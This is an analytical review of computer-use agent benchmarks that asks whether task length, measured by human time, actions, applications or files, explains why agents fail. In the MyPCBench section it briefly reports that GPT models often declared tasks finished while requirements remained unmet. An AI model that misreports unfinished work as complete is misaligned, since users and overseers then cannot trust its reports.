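This assumption matters more the further the score is from 50%. If every task took 155 seconds, an agent that completed half of them would have a horizon of 155 seconds whatever the slope. An agent that completed 80% would have a horizon of over an hour with a slope of 0.3, about 13 minutes with a slope of 0.6, and about 6 minutes with a slope of 1.2. METR warns of large errors when the horizon is far from the benchmark's median task length, as it would be with today's high scores. When METR tested the shortcut on its own tasks, the results were usually within 25% of the full method's, but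 the slope of 0.6 came from those same tasks.

Even with these uncertainties, a gap of 40 to 100 times suggests that human time leaves out something important about computer use. An agent that could handle programming tasks that take a person an hour would often fail at computer-use tasks that take a person a few minutes. METR suggested that poor mouse-control tools might be part of the reason, but doubted that they explained the results on WebArena, where agents could read a page's underlying structure.

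METR also leaves a benchmark out of its main time-horizon analysis if *b* is below 0.25 for more than half of the models. At a slope of 0.25, doubling the human time multiplies the odds of failure by only 1.28, so human time is a weak predictor of whether an agent will succeed.

Video length is METR's main example of a measure that fails. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly about videos of less than 2 minutes and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If we take 1 minute and 42 minutes as typical lengths and don't correct for lucky guesses, the log-odds of a correct answer fall by only about 0.14 each time video length doubles. To test whether this was because long videos contain a lot of irrelevant material, METR ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions from a benchmark that marks the relevant segments. The length of those segments also made little or no difference.

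METR's explanation is that a longer video does not require more steps. A question about three moments in a film still involves three moments if the film is twice as long. A person can also skip ahead, so video length isn't a good guide to how long a person takes. The same could be true of a computer-use task with a longer document or a fuller inbox, if the agent can search for what it needs.

METR did not apply this test to OSWorld, because it had assumed a slope for OSWorld that passes. METR's list of possible future experiments begins with obtaining results for individual tasks on OSWorld and three other benchmarks.

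Even passing the test would not have shown that length makes the tasks hard. The slope was steeper on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, than on METR's own tasks. METR suspects this is because the hard problems there are harder in ways other than being longer. The curve alone therefore doesn't show whether a steep slope comes from a strong effect of length or from a strong confound.

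METR has since moved to a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, still mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. As of September 2026, METR had last updated its page on 8 May, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. To measure horizons that long, METR would need many tasks of about that length and people willing to complete them. The page has no figures for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, two of the models tested on OSWorld 2.0.

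### Pointing, typing, thinking and waiting

In 1980, Stuart Card, Thomas Moran and Allen Newell proposed the keystroke-level model, which predicts how long an experienced user needs for a known sequence of operations. According to *Evaluating the Viability of Additive Models to Predict Task Completion Time* (2026), the model adds up the time spent pressing keys, pointing, moving the hands between mouse and keyboard, drawing, preparing mentally, and waiting for the system to respond. In the original user study, its predictions were off by about 20%.

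*From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026), a paper on engineering-design software, uses typical values for most of these components: 0.28 seconds per keystroke, 1.1 seconds to point, 0.2 seconds to click, 0.4 seconds to move a hand between devices, and 1.35 seconds for each act of mental preparation. At these values, someone filling in one field of an expense form who moves a hand to the mouse, points at the field, clicks, moves back to the keyboard, thinks, and types the five-digit account code 10120 needs 0.4 + 1.1 + 0.2 + 0.4 + 1.35 + 1.4 = 4.85 seconds. Thinking takes more than a quarter of that time, but an action count would include only the click and the typed string.

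The model applies to a user who already knows the code. A user who has to find it in a policy document might read for a minute before taking the same two actions. Mental preparation in the model is a short, fixed pause before a routine operation and doesn't include working out what to do.

A rough comparison with OSWorld shows how much this leaves out. The median task requires 6 actions, according to Epoch AI. If all six are clicks and each follows a moment of thought, the model predicts about 16 seconds, or about 30 if three of them are instead typed strings of 20 characters. The students' median time was 112 seconds. The two medians may not belong to the same task, and the students probably took more than the minimum number of actions. Still, they likely spent most of their time reading, searching for controls, correcting mistakes and waiting, and only a small part on the required operations.

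Small controls add only a little to human completion time. Under Fitts's law, as given in *A novel soft keyboard for touchscreen phones* (2013), the time needed to reach a target increases linearly with log₂(*A*/*W* + 1), where *A* is the distance to the target and *W* is its width. Shrinking a button from 100 pixels to 10, at a distance of 1,000 pixels, raises this value from 3.5 to 6.7. The part of the pointing time that depends on the target nearly doubles, but this probably adds less than about a second for a person. For an agent with poor grounding, the same change could make the task impossible, as it was for the agent that spent 100 steps failing to click an "Open" button.

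*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) adapts the model to agents that use text-based terminal programs. It separates the effort of interpreting the interface from the effort of operating it, instead of combining them into one time prediction. This is useful because an agent can be much better than a person at one and much worse at the other, and human completion time combines the two.

### When time and action counts disagree

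*OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, November 2026) shows that human time and action counts can rank the same groups of tasks in opposite orders. The benchmark has 300 tasks, with 48 on each of six platforms and 12 that combine a desktop with a phone. Its human data come from recordings of people with basic software skills who had not seen the tasks before. Android tasks took them an average of 45.63 actions and 207.00 seconds. The macOS tasks took nearly twice as many actions on average (89.43) but 20% less time (165.41 seconds).

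On average, people took 4.5 seconds per action on Android and 1.8 on macOS. The macOS figure is below the keystroke-level model's estimate for a single click that requires thought, so many of those actions were probably quick key presses or clicks that needed no new decision. At the macOS pace, people would have finished on Android in about 84 seconds, more than two minutes sooner than they did.

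Shen and colleagues attribute the difference to slow feedback from the device, the time needed to start and navigate applications, and the need to inspect files and check that changes had been saved. They do not say how much each contributed. The tasks on the two platforms also differed, which may explain some of the gap. The annotators tried to make the platforms comparable by matching the expected number of actions, but the actual averages still differed by a factor of two.

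Neither measure predicts agents' performance on these platforms very well. The average human time was almost the same on iOS, Linux, Windows and Android, between 207 and 213 seconds, and people succeeded on 73% to 78% of the tasks on each. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 85.4% on Linux, 81.3% on Android, 62.5% on Windows and 41.7% on iOS. On macOS, where people were fastest, it completed 54.2%. These results cover only five platforms with different tasks on each, so they are weak evidence of how length affects success within a platform. But an agent can succeed about twice as often on one group of tasks as on another that takes people the same time.

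Shen and colleagues also describe their tasks as taking 1.8 times as long as OSWorld's, but they compare their own average with OSWorld's median. Many OSWorld tasks took 900 seconds or more, which raises an average much more than a median. Comparing the two averages would probably give a smaller ratio, and OSWorld's average could even be the higher one.

A person might take ten minutes to make two hundred routine edits, work out one difficult formula, find a setting in an unfamiliar program, or wait for a video to export. The time-horizon formula gives all four tasks the same *t* and so the same predicted success. But an agent would have many chances to make a mistake in the edits, might or might not be able to work out the formula, could already know where the setting is, and would only have to wait for the video.

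Of these four tasks, the edits come closest to measuring length alone, because they have many steps and none is harder than the others. But METR's definition of a task would probably exclude them. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since many people could share the work. This rule is sensible for measuring which jobs an agent can take on, but it also means that METR's long tasks are rarely just longer versions of its short ones.

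## What do the numbers of applications and files measure?

Counting the applications or files in a task is easier than timing people, and the count seems to reflect the work of moving between programs or files. Someone who copies a figure from an email into a spreadsheet has to leave one program, remember the figure and find the right place in another. But the count depends on what qualifies as an application or a file, and tasks that involve more of either usually take more steps.

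### Rules for counting applications

The number of applications in a task depends on how websites are counted. *OSWORLD 2.0* counts each website that the benchmark hosts as a separate service, because it stands in for a real platform such as an email provider or a bank. Incidental browsing on the open web counts as one application, Chrome. A different rule could count everything in the browser as one application, because it all shares the same window, tabs and address bar.

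Evaluators must also decide whether to count the applications that a task requires or those that agents open. The expense claim requires a word processor and three websites, and the agent also opened a terminal, so together these choices give four different totals.

| | Each website counts | The browser counts once |
|---|---|---|
| Applications the task requires | 4 | 2 |
| Applications the agent used | 5 | 3 |

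Whether to count each website as a separate application depends on what we think makes extra applications difficult. If the difficulty comes from learning a new layout or carrying information between accounts, each site should count. If it comes from switching between windows, the browser should probably count once.

In OSWorld 2.0, 64.8% of tasks need two or more applications or services, based on their instructions and setup alone. The share rises to 75.9% when the count includes applications that agents used during their runs. About 12 of the 108 tasks therefore count as multi-application only because of what agents did. The second count has the same weakness as a realised step count, because an agent that opens a terminal to save time, or opens the wrong program, makes the task look broader than it is.

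Application counts also grow much more slowly than human time. With agents' choices included, OSWorld 2.0 tasks involve an average of 2.44 applications, compared with 1.35 in the original OSWorld. This is a 1.8-fold increase, while the reported increase in median human time is 48-fold. Most of the extra time must come from doing more work within each application. Single-application tasks in OSWorld 2.0 often require deep use of specialised creative, engineering or scientific software, so they are not necessarily short or easy.

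### Success by number of applications

*MYPCBENCH* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) compares agents' success on tasks with different numbers of applications. The tasks take place on a simulated personal computer belonging to Michael Scott, a character from the television series *The Office*. His emails, bank transactions, bookings and messages are spread across 17 websites, and the computer also has an office suite and a file manager. Each of the 184 tasks involves 1 to 19 applications, a range that is possible only because every website counts as a separate application. A language model checks each run against 3 to 13 criteria.

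Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest of the six models tested, met every criterion on 66% of single-application tasks but on only 36% of the 22 tasks with seven or more applications. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 46% to 14%, and GPT-5.5 completed one of the 22. The rates for tasks with seven or more applications are imprecise because there are so few of them. Opus completed 8, and an agent with a true success rate of 50% would complete 8 or fewer about one time in seven.

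Part of the fall could come from the grading. If an agent meets each criterion with a probability of 90%, independently of the others, it will complete 59% of tasks with five criteria and 35% of tasks with ten. That drop is almost as large as Opus's, although no criterion has become harder to meet.

Tasks with more applications may well have more criteria. For example, the task of planning an awards ceremony uses 10 applications and has nine criteria, compared with an average of 6.5 across the benchmark. Jang and colleagues' breakdown by number of applications gives scores and task counts, but not criteria counts. Each published task includes its criteria, so anyone could check by counting them.

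Partial scores also fall, even though they avoid much of this problem. Adding equally easy criteria does not lower the average share of them that an agent meets.

| Applications | Tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | Qwen 3.5 35B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 | 87.4% | 69.9% | 67.3% | 44.8% |
| 2–3 | 72 | 82.4% | 66.8% | 63.1% | 49.0% |
| 4–6 | 31 | 79.8% | 61.8% | 32.6% | 33.0% |
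| 7 or more | 22 | 67.9% | 54.1% | 19.5% | 28.3% |

A larger number of criteria therefore can't be the whole explanation, and for Opus it may not be needed. On single-application tasks, Opus had a partial score of 87.4% and a completion rate of 66%, roughly what three independent criteria per task would produce (0.874³ is about 0.67). The tasks actually have more criteria than that, but failures tend to occur together. If the same relationship held for tasks with seven or more applications, Opus's partial score of 67.9% would imply a completion rate of 0.679³, or about 31%. It completed 36%. A similar calculation for Sonnet gives about 26%, but it completed only 14%, so extra criteria may have contributed there, although the difference is only about three tasks.

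The partial scores still don't show that the number of applications caused the decline. Jang and colleagues stopped every run after 100 calls to the model. Opus takes one action per call, so it was limited to 100 actions, and it was still completing additional tasks close to that limit. It completed the awards ceremony plan in 99 actions. It may therefore have failed some tasks with many applications because it ran out of actions. GPT-5.5 can take several actions per call and completed a few tasks with more than 100 actions, but it gained little after about 60, so the limit probably matters less for it. Its partial score nevertheless fell much further than Opus's. The GPT models often declared a task finished when some requirements were still unmet.

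Tasks that involve more applications also tend to involve different work. Many of the narrower tasks require one concrete action, such as sending somebody money. Tasks that coordinate several applications typically require the agent to write a document, send messages and update calendars. GPT-5.5 earned 73.6% of the credit on the narrower tasks and 32.5% on the tasks that coordinate several applications. Writing a good document might be harder than sending money even within a single application.

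One type of failure, never opening a needed application, does seem tied to the number of applications. When Jang and colleagues sorted failed criteria by cause, 323 of the 884 they classified involved this failure. In one run, the agent visited nine applications but not the restaurant site where it was supposed to make a reservation. Still, missing an application may be no different from forgetting one line of a long form. It also often happened in runs that the agent ended early, so the two problems are hard to separate.

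### How much of the drop could step count explain?

*MAS-Bench* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives reference action counts for both single- and cross-application tasks, so we can estimate how much of a drop to expect from length alone. It has 92 Android tasks that use one application and 47 that use two to four. Three experienced users performed each task by hand, and the shortest solution became the reference. These reference solutions averaged 9.27 actions for single-application tasks and 17.66 for cross-application tasks.

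Zhao and colleagues built most of the cross-application tasks by combining operations from the single-application tasks, such as searching for a product and then emailing the result. The steps could therefore plausibly be about equally hard in both groups, as the compounding formula *p*ⁿ assumes.

T3A, an agent that reads a structured list of the controls on the screen, completed 51.1% of the single-application tasks. If we treat each of those tasks as 9.27 equally risky steps, its success rate per step, *p*, is about 93.0%, since *p*⁹·²⁷ = 0.511. At that rate, it would complete about 28% of tasks with 17.66 steps, but it actually completed 34.0% of the cross-application tasks. The table repeats the calculation for other agents.

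| Agent | One application | Several applications, predicted | Several applications, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5V | 53.3% | 30% | 51.1% |
| T3A | 51.1% | 28% | 34.0% |
| M3A | 56.5% | 34% | 38.3% |
| MAI-UI-8B | 56.5% | 34% | 34.0% |
| MobileAgentV2 | 44.6% | 21% | 17.0% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 38.0% | 16% | 10.6% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 40.2% | 18% | 8.5% |

For most of these agents, the prediction is within about ten percentage points of the result. The additional steps alone could therefore produce most of a large drop on cross-application tasks, so such a drop is weak evidence that switching applications is difficult. The differences between agents are also hard to interpret. Out of 47 tasks, T3A completed about three more than predicted and GUI-Owl-7B about four fewer, which could be chance. GLM-4.5V completed about ten more than predicted, which is harder to attribute to chance, although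 the most extreme of several agents will always look unusual.

The calculation can't show that step count caused the drop. Switching between applications might make each step harder, while the agent's ability to repair mistakes makes long tasks easier than the formula implies. If these effects were about equal, they would cancel out, and the prediction would match the results even though the formula leaves out both. The formula also assumes that every task in a group has the same length and every step has the same risk, although both must vary.

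The choice of formula can change whether an agent appears to do better or worse than expected from its number of actions. If the odds of failure rose with the number of actions as they do with human time in METR's curve, at a slope of 0.6, T3A's predicted success on cross-application tasks would be about 37%, slightly above its actual 34.0%. GUI-Owl-7B's would be 28%, more than three times its actual rate. METR's slope comes from human times on software tasks, so there is no particular reason to prefer it here. But because the predictions depend on the formula, we can't treat the difference between the predicted and actual drops as the effect of applications.

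A second experiment by Zhao and colleagues is more informative because it changes how agents do the tasks but not the tasks themselves. They gave agents shortcuts, such as a link that opens Amazon's search results directly. MobileAgentV2's success rate rose from 44.6% to 64.1% on single-application tasks and from 17.0% to 61.7% on cross-application tasks. The gap between the two shrank from 28 percentage points to 2, even though the cross-application tasks involved as many applications as before and still took more than twice as many actions as the single-application tasks (20.4 compared with 9.1).

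Once MobileAgentV2 had shortcuts, neither the number of applications nor the number of actions made cross-application tasks much harder for it. Much of the original difficulty probably came from the operations that the shortcuts replaced, such as finding a page and selecting the right controls on it. This result does not hold for every agent. Shortcuts helped GLM-4.5V mainly on single-application tasks, where its score rose to 73.9%, compared with 57.4% on cross-application tasks. The gap between its two scores grew from about 2 points to more than 16.

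### Levels that combine steps and applications

Some benchmarks use both to define difficulty, which makes the two even harder to separate. *NaturalGAIA* (Zheng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) builds its tasks from chains of lookups in which each answer is needed for the next. For example, an agent might have to find out who wrote a song, then where that person was born, and then how to get to a museum there. The tasks come in three levels.

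| Level | Lookups | Applications |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–2 | 1–2 |
| 2 | 3–4 | 3–5 |
| 3 | 5–7 | Up to 7 |

With Claude Sonnet 4.5 running Zheng and colleagues' agent, first-attempt success fell from 66.7% at level 1 to 50% at level 2 and 40% at level 3. Tasks at higher levels have more lookups and usually more applications, so two explanations could account for the decline equally well. Each additional lookup may be another chance to fail, with applications making no difference, or agents may cope well with long chains but make mistakes when they move between applications.

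More runs would make the three success rates more precise but wouldn't help choose between these explanations. Results for individual tasks might help if some level 3 tasks use only a few applications, but the levels leave out the most useful comparisons. They don't allow a comparison between a chain of six lookups across six applications and a chain of two lookups across the same six, and their definitions don't require long chains within a single application. Zheng and colleagues' main score has the same problem because it gives more weight to tasks with longer chains and more applications.

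MAS-Bench also combines the number of applications with the number of actions in its difficulty levels for cross-application tasks. The easiest level has two applications and typically at most 12 actions, while the hardest has three or four applications and typically at least 20 actions. These levels are reasonable for sorting tasks by difficulty, but much less useful for finding out why the hard tasks are hard.

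NaturalGAIA's method of building tasks could support a better comparison. Zheng and colleagues first lay out a chain of lookups and then assign each one to a suitable application. They could write one chain of six lookups that an agent can complete in a browser alone or in six applications. Both versions would require the same reasoning, although the six applications would also differ in how familiar they were and how easy their controls were to use.

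### What counts as more files

No study appears to have isolated how the number of files affects agents' success, partly because "more files" can describe very different tasks.

An agent that enters twenty receipts into the same form repeats similar work for each file. *OS-Marathon* (Wu, Ai and colleagues, 2026) defines such tasks as a series of similar subtasks. The number of files is a fairly good measure of their length, at least if the agent processes the files one at a time instead of writing a script.

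The number of files is a less useful measure when the files depend on one another. To update a budget, an agent might have to work out which of three drafts is current, find the spreadsheet behind a chart and check both against an email. The number of pairs that could be related grows faster than the number of files, from 10 pairs for five files to 45 for ten, although most pairs in a real task are unrelated.

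*Workspace-Bench 1.0* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) records the files needed for each of 388 office tasks and the links between those files. The agents work mainly with file tools and commands, so this is not a test of screen and mouse control. A task requires 4.7 files and 5.1 links on average. One could also report a much larger file count, because the agent has to find those files in a workspace that contains 4,095 on average.

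Workspace size does not seem to determine how well agents do. The researcher's workspace is the largest, with 11,020 files, and the product manager's is the smallest, with 1,379. Yet most agents did better on the researcher's tasks, probably because these involved more code and structured data. Agents were better at identifying relevant files than the relationships between them. Their weakest skills included tracing versions of a document and combining information from different file types.

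Tang and colleagues report an average score of 51.4% on easy tasks, 46.0% on medium ones and 35.7% on hard ones. The difficulty levels depend mainly on which skills a task requires, so the decline does not show how success changes with the number of files. For five tasks rated hard, they list the number of input files and the criteria that each of 28 combinations of model and agent software met. Averaging over the combinations gives the following scores.

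| Task | Input files | Average share of criteria met |
|---|---|---|
| Report on disparities in cancer mortality | 4 | 52% |
| Plan for the second half of the year | 4 | 22% |
| Review of a two-day strategy meeting | 7 | 14% |
| Permissions for five e-commerce roles | 8 | 72% |
| Product strategy for several markets | 9 | 55% |

The scores of the two tasks with four files differ by 30 percentage points, and the task with eight files has the highest score. Five tasks are too few to rule out an effect of file count, particularly since all of them are rated hard, but they show that other differences between tasks can outweigh it. For example, the strategy meeting task includes audio transcripts, survey results and behavioural logs, while the permissions task relies on rules, records and role definitions.

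*BC-Bench* (2026), a test of coding agents on business-management software, compares success by number of files, but it counts the files that the reference solution changes rather than the files an agent has to read. Accuracy is more than 20 percentage points lower when the solution changes more than one file, and more than 25 points lower when it changes more than 10 lines. GPT-5.2, for instance, solved 75.6% of tasks that needed at most 10 changed lines and 38.3% of those that needed 11 to 25. Solutions that change several files probably tend to be longer, so their length may explain most of the difference between single-file and multi-file tasks. To separate the two effects, we would need to compare single-file and multi-file solutions of the same length.

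A large file can make a task long without raising the number of applications or files. *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026) tests agents on an archive of scanned financial records. Agents typically find the right volume by its file name and pass it to a document-reading service within a minute. They then have to locate the right figure and decide whether to trust it, and many attempts fail. In 30 of the failed replies, the agent's own check pointed to the correct answer, but the agent reported the printed figure anyway.

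## Do agents fail on longer tasks because those tasks are harder in other ways?

Agents complete a smaller share of long tasks than short ones on most benchmarks that report both. This difference alone doesn't show whether the extra steps cause the failures or the long tasks also have harder steps. To help distinguish these explanations, evaluators can check whether people also fail more often on the same long tasks, and whether agents still do worse on longer tasks of the same kind.

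### Success by human time

Yuan and colleagues divided the 108 tasks in *OSWORLD 2.0* into five bands, using their annotators' estimates of how long a skilled person would need. The table shows how often four models passed every checkpoint within 500 steps.

| Human time | Tasks | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 24.0% | 20.0% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
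| 45–90 minutes | 21 | 19.0% | 19.0% | 14.3% | 9.5% |
| 90–137 minutes | 24 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| 137–163 minutes | 21 | 4.8% | 5.0% | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| 163–360 minutes | 17 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

These percentages come from very few successes. GPT-5.5 completed 6, 4, 4, 1 and 0 tasks in the five bands. The first band's 6 successes out of 25 are compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 45%, and an agent with a true rate of 16% would complete none of the last band's 17 tasks about one time in twenty. If the first and last bands had the same true rate, a split at least as unlikely as this one would occur by chance with a probability of about 0.07 (two-sided Fisher exact test).

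That test leaves out the three bands in between. A test for a steady trend across all five gives a p-value of about 0.01, so GPT-5.5 probably does complete fewer of the longer tasks. The other models add less evidence than they seem to. All four failed the same 17 tasks in the last band, for a total of 68 failed runs. If several of those tasks share an unusually demanding requirement, all four models will fail them for the same reason.

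The shape of the decline is even less certain. Suppose typical tasks in the first and last bands take 25 and 210 minutes. If an agent's odds of failure rose as they do on METR's software tasks, an agent that completed 24% of the first band would complete about 5% of the last. With 17 tasks in the last band, it would complete fewer than one on average, and none about 44% of the time. If every minute carried the same risk of failure instead, it would almost certainly complete none. The zero in the last band is therefore consistent with both curves.

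The middle bands are more informative. If the risk of failure per minute were constant, a success rate of 24% at 25 minutes would fall to less than 1% at 90 minutes, but GPT-5.5 completed 16.7% of the tasks in the 90–137 minute band. Its failures on the shorter tasks therefore can't come mainly from the same per-minute risk on every task. Some of those tasks must be much harder for it than others that take people about as long.

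The step limit could explain part of the decline for some models. Yuan and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label the behaviour in each run, and people verified the labels. A shortage of steps or time substantially limited 26 of Claude Opus 4.7's 108 runs and 34 of MiniMax M3's, but only one of GPT-5.5's. GPT-5.5 still has one of the steepest declines, so it must have failed most of the long tasks for other reasons.

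### Newer models

Published results for models released in autumn 2026 mostly give overall scores. OpenAI reports 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 for GPT-6 Astra and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but these scores include partial credit and are averaged over tasks of all lengths. *Hybrid Computer Use* (2026) also summarises its runs of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on all 108 tasks with an average score and the share of tasks that earned full credit.

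An overall score doesn't show whether agents have improved on the longest tasks. Steel.dev lists a completion rate of 41.7% for Claude Fable 5.1, from a run with modified tasks and grading. That rate corresponds to 45 of the 108 tasks. Because 70 tasks fall in the three shortest bands, Fable 5.1 could have reached that score by completing none of the tasks longer than 137 minutes, or by completing a third of them.

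On easier benchmarks, the newest agents fail too rarely to show a decline with task length. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) reports scores of 98% for GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 on 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. The company also looked for ways to make the tasks harder, but found none that would fairly distinguish the best models' ability to use a browser. Most of the remaining errors are misread values, which can occur on short or long tasks.

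### Success by number of actions

In *AppSim-Bench*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) also found a decline, using many more tasks. They built simulated versions of 17 Chinese and English phone apps, including WeChat and Uber Eats, and tested 19 agents on 557 tasks. They measured each task's length by the number of actions in a human-annotated solution.

| Reference actions | Tasks | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 |
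|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 | 282 | 59.22% | 58.87% | 56.38% | 43.62% |
| 6–10 | 140 | 52.14% | 54.29% | 52.86% | 31.43% |
| 11 or more | 135 | 27.41% | 28.15% | 33.33% | 14.07% |

All 19 agents did worse in each longer band. GPT-5's success rate fell by 17 percentage points between the middle and longest bands, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8 to 27 points, so the drop is very unlikely to be due to chance. A different model leads in each band, but only by one, two and three tasks respectively, which is too few to conclude that some models are better suited to long tasks than others.

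The completion rate falls much less from the first band to the second than it would under the formula *p*ⁿ. If typical tasks in those bands take four and eight actions, an agent that completes 59% of the shorter ones should complete about 35% of the longer ones, but Claude Opus 4.7 completed 54%. Many of its failures on short tasks must therefore come from something that does not recur with each action, such as a calculation the agent cannot do.

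Feng and colleagues' other results support this explanation. The tasks that no agent completed made up 28.55% of the total. About a third of all tasks require reasoning about numbers, such as adding up prices or finding every product below a certain price. They audited 1,287 steps from such tasks in one app and found only one in which the agent had misread or wrongly extracted information. The failures came almost entirely from reasoning, which adds nothing to the reference action count.

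Success also varies with the app. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 60.07% of tasks in the Chinese apps and 40.15% in the English ones, and the other leading models had similar gaps. If the long tasks are concentrated in the English apps, some of the apparent effect of length is due to the apps. Feng and colleagues report success by length and by language separately in their main results, but checking this would require success rates by length within each language.

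The 50-step limit may have made GPT-5's decline steeper. On the tasks it completed, GPT-5 took an average of 2.94 times as many actions as the human solution. At that pace, it would reach the limit on any task whose human solution takes more than about 17 actions. GPT-5 used all 50 steps in 136 runs and failed every one. But in 105 of those runs it repeated the same action at least three times in a row, so more steps might not have helped much.

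Comparing benchmarks gives even weaker evidence. In *AndroidLens* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the best agent completed 12.7% of 571 phone tasks, which average 26 actions. But more than half of those tasks involve several apps, and Cao and colleagues list small controls and interruptions to memory when switching apps among the difficulties. The tasks differ from those in AppSim-Bench in so many ways that we can learn little about the effect of length from the lower score.

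### Tasks that people finish quickly

If the time people need for a task reflected everything that makes it difficult, agents should do well on tasks that people finish quickly. Yuan and colleagues tested this by averaging five models' partial scores on each OSWorld 2.0 task. They called a task easy for agents if the average was above 0.7 and hard if it was below 0.3.

Of the tasks that take people less than 30 minutes, 11.1% were easy for agents and 44.4% were hard. Of those that take more than two hours, 76.3% were hard. The percentages fit groups of 9 tasks under 30 minutes, 61 between 30 minutes and two hours, and 38 over two hours, so 4 of the 9 shortest tasks and 29 of the 38 longest were hard. A Fisher test comparing these proportions gives a p-value of about 0.10, so even the difference between the shortest and longest tasks is uncertain.

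The results still suggest that the time a person needs for a task doesn't capture everything that makes it difficult for agents. Four tasks that a skilled person could finish in half an hour were hard for agents, while nine tasks that take people more than two hours were not. Yuan and colleagues attribute the difficulty of the short tasks to demands such as closing a moving pop-up or visually checking an edited video.

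The finding that only one short task was easy is less striking because few tasks of any length could have reached an average of 0.7 across five models. Even the best model in the benchmark had an average partial score of about 0.55. The result depends as much on the thresholds, which Yuan and colleagues describe as illustrative, as on the tasks.

Strict grading alone probably doesn't explain the decline. Longer tasks might have more checkpoints, and an agent has to pass them all, but on most long tasks agents missed much more than a final detail. Their average partial score was below 0.3 on 29 of the 38 tasks over two hours. This conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' claim that partial scores stay high on the longest tasks while completion collapses, a pattern that would point to strict grading.

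A more basic problem is that Yuan and colleagues use human time to measure how hard a task is for people, although time doesn't distinguish many routine steps from a few hard ones. The comparison can show that agents struggle with some tasks that people finish quickly, but not whether the tasks that take people a long time have more steps, harder steps or both.

Yuan and colleagues contrast their results with those of Kwa and colleagues, who found that human time predicts agents' success on software tasks. The two sets of results may be more alike than this contrast suggests. In both, agents do worse on average as tasks take humans longer, and GPT-5's results also varied widely among METR tasks of similar length.

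### Whether people fail too

To separate difficulty from time, we need another measure of how hard tasks are for people, such as their success rate. *UI-CUBE* (Cristescu, Talmacel and colleagues, 2025) tested people and agents on 136 simple tasks, such as choosing a date from a calendar, and 90 complex ones, such as filing an expense report in imitation business software. The human testers had not used the applications before.

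People needed an average of 5.6 actions on the simple tasks and 41.4 on the complex ones. Their success rate fell from 97.9% to 61.2%, and the success rates of five agents from 2025 fell from 67–85% to 9–19%. People may have done worse on the complex tasks only because they had more chances to make a slip in 41 actions than in 6, so their lower success rate doesn't show that those tasks are intrinsically harder.

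We can estimate how much of each decline the additional actions alone would produce. If people's failures on simple tasks came from the same risk of failure at each of 5.6 actions, they would succeed on about 85% of tasks with 41.4 actions. The table gives the same calculation for the agents. UIPathScreenAgent is Cristescu and colleagues' own agent, which they ran with three models as its planner.

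| | Simple tasks | Complex tasks, predicted | Complex tasks, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.9% | 85% | 61.2% |
| UIPathScreenAgent with GPT-5 | 84.8% | 30% | 19.4% |
| UIPathScreenAgent with GPT-5 mini | 77.0% | 14% | 18.4% |
| OpenAI computer-use-preview | 70.3% | 7% | 10.5% |
| UIPathScreenAgent with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.6% | 6% | 11.9% |
| Claude Computer Use 4.0 | 66.7% | 5% | 9.5% |

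People did much worse on the complex tasks than their error rate on simple tasks predicts, so something other than the number of actions probably made those tasks harder for them. Four of the five agents did slightly better than predicted, but the complex tasks may still have been harder for them in other ways. The agents may have failed many simple tasks because of a particular control, such as an analogue clock face, that complex tasks don't use at every step. In that case, the prediction would exaggerate the effect of adding steps and hide the effect of making them harder.

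The agents achieved 68–87% of the human success rate on simple tasks but only 15–32% on complex ones. Cristescu and colleagues argue that the agents would have kept pace with people if the problem were only one of scale, and infer that current agents have fundamental limitations in memory and planning. But compounding errors would also widen the gap. If a person gets 99% of steps right and an agent gets 95% right, the person would complete 95% of five-step tasks and the agent 77%. On forty-step tasks, the person would complete 67% and the agent 13%. The agent would fall from about four-fifths of the human success rate to one-fifth, even though its reliability at each step stayed the same.

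Cristescu and colleagues suggest four reasons for the decline in human performance. The instructions were complicated, the testers didn't know the applications, and some tasks required more than 150 steps with no mistakes allowed. Testers also had to type some answers in JSON, a data format in which a missing comma can make the whole answer invalid. Of these reasons, only the long sequences of steps clearly relate to task length, and the JSON requirement has little to do with the work itself.

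Results for individual groups of tasks suggest that length was not the main reason.

| Group of tasks | Average human actions | Human success |
|---|---|---|
| Input forms (simple) | 11.3 | 90.0% |
| Workday, personnel software | 14.3 | 62.5% |
| SAP, stock management | 33.6 | 50.0% |
| Concur, expenses | 34.1 | 50.0% |
| Salesforce, customer records | 55.5 | 62.5% |
| Copying and pasting data | 72.9 | 53.3% |
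| Business processes | 75.4 | 50.0% |

The Workday tasks took people only three more actions on average than the input forms, but people succeeded much less often on them. Among the complex groups, success hardly changes between 14 and 75 actions. These rates are imprecise because each business application has eight tasks, but they are more consistent with a difference in the kind of task than with a steady effect of length. The exact size of the overall decline in human success is also uncertain. Most of the agents' success rates on complex tasks are consistent with a total of 67 tasks rather than 90, and eight project-board tasks are listed as simple in the table of human results but as complex in the task list.

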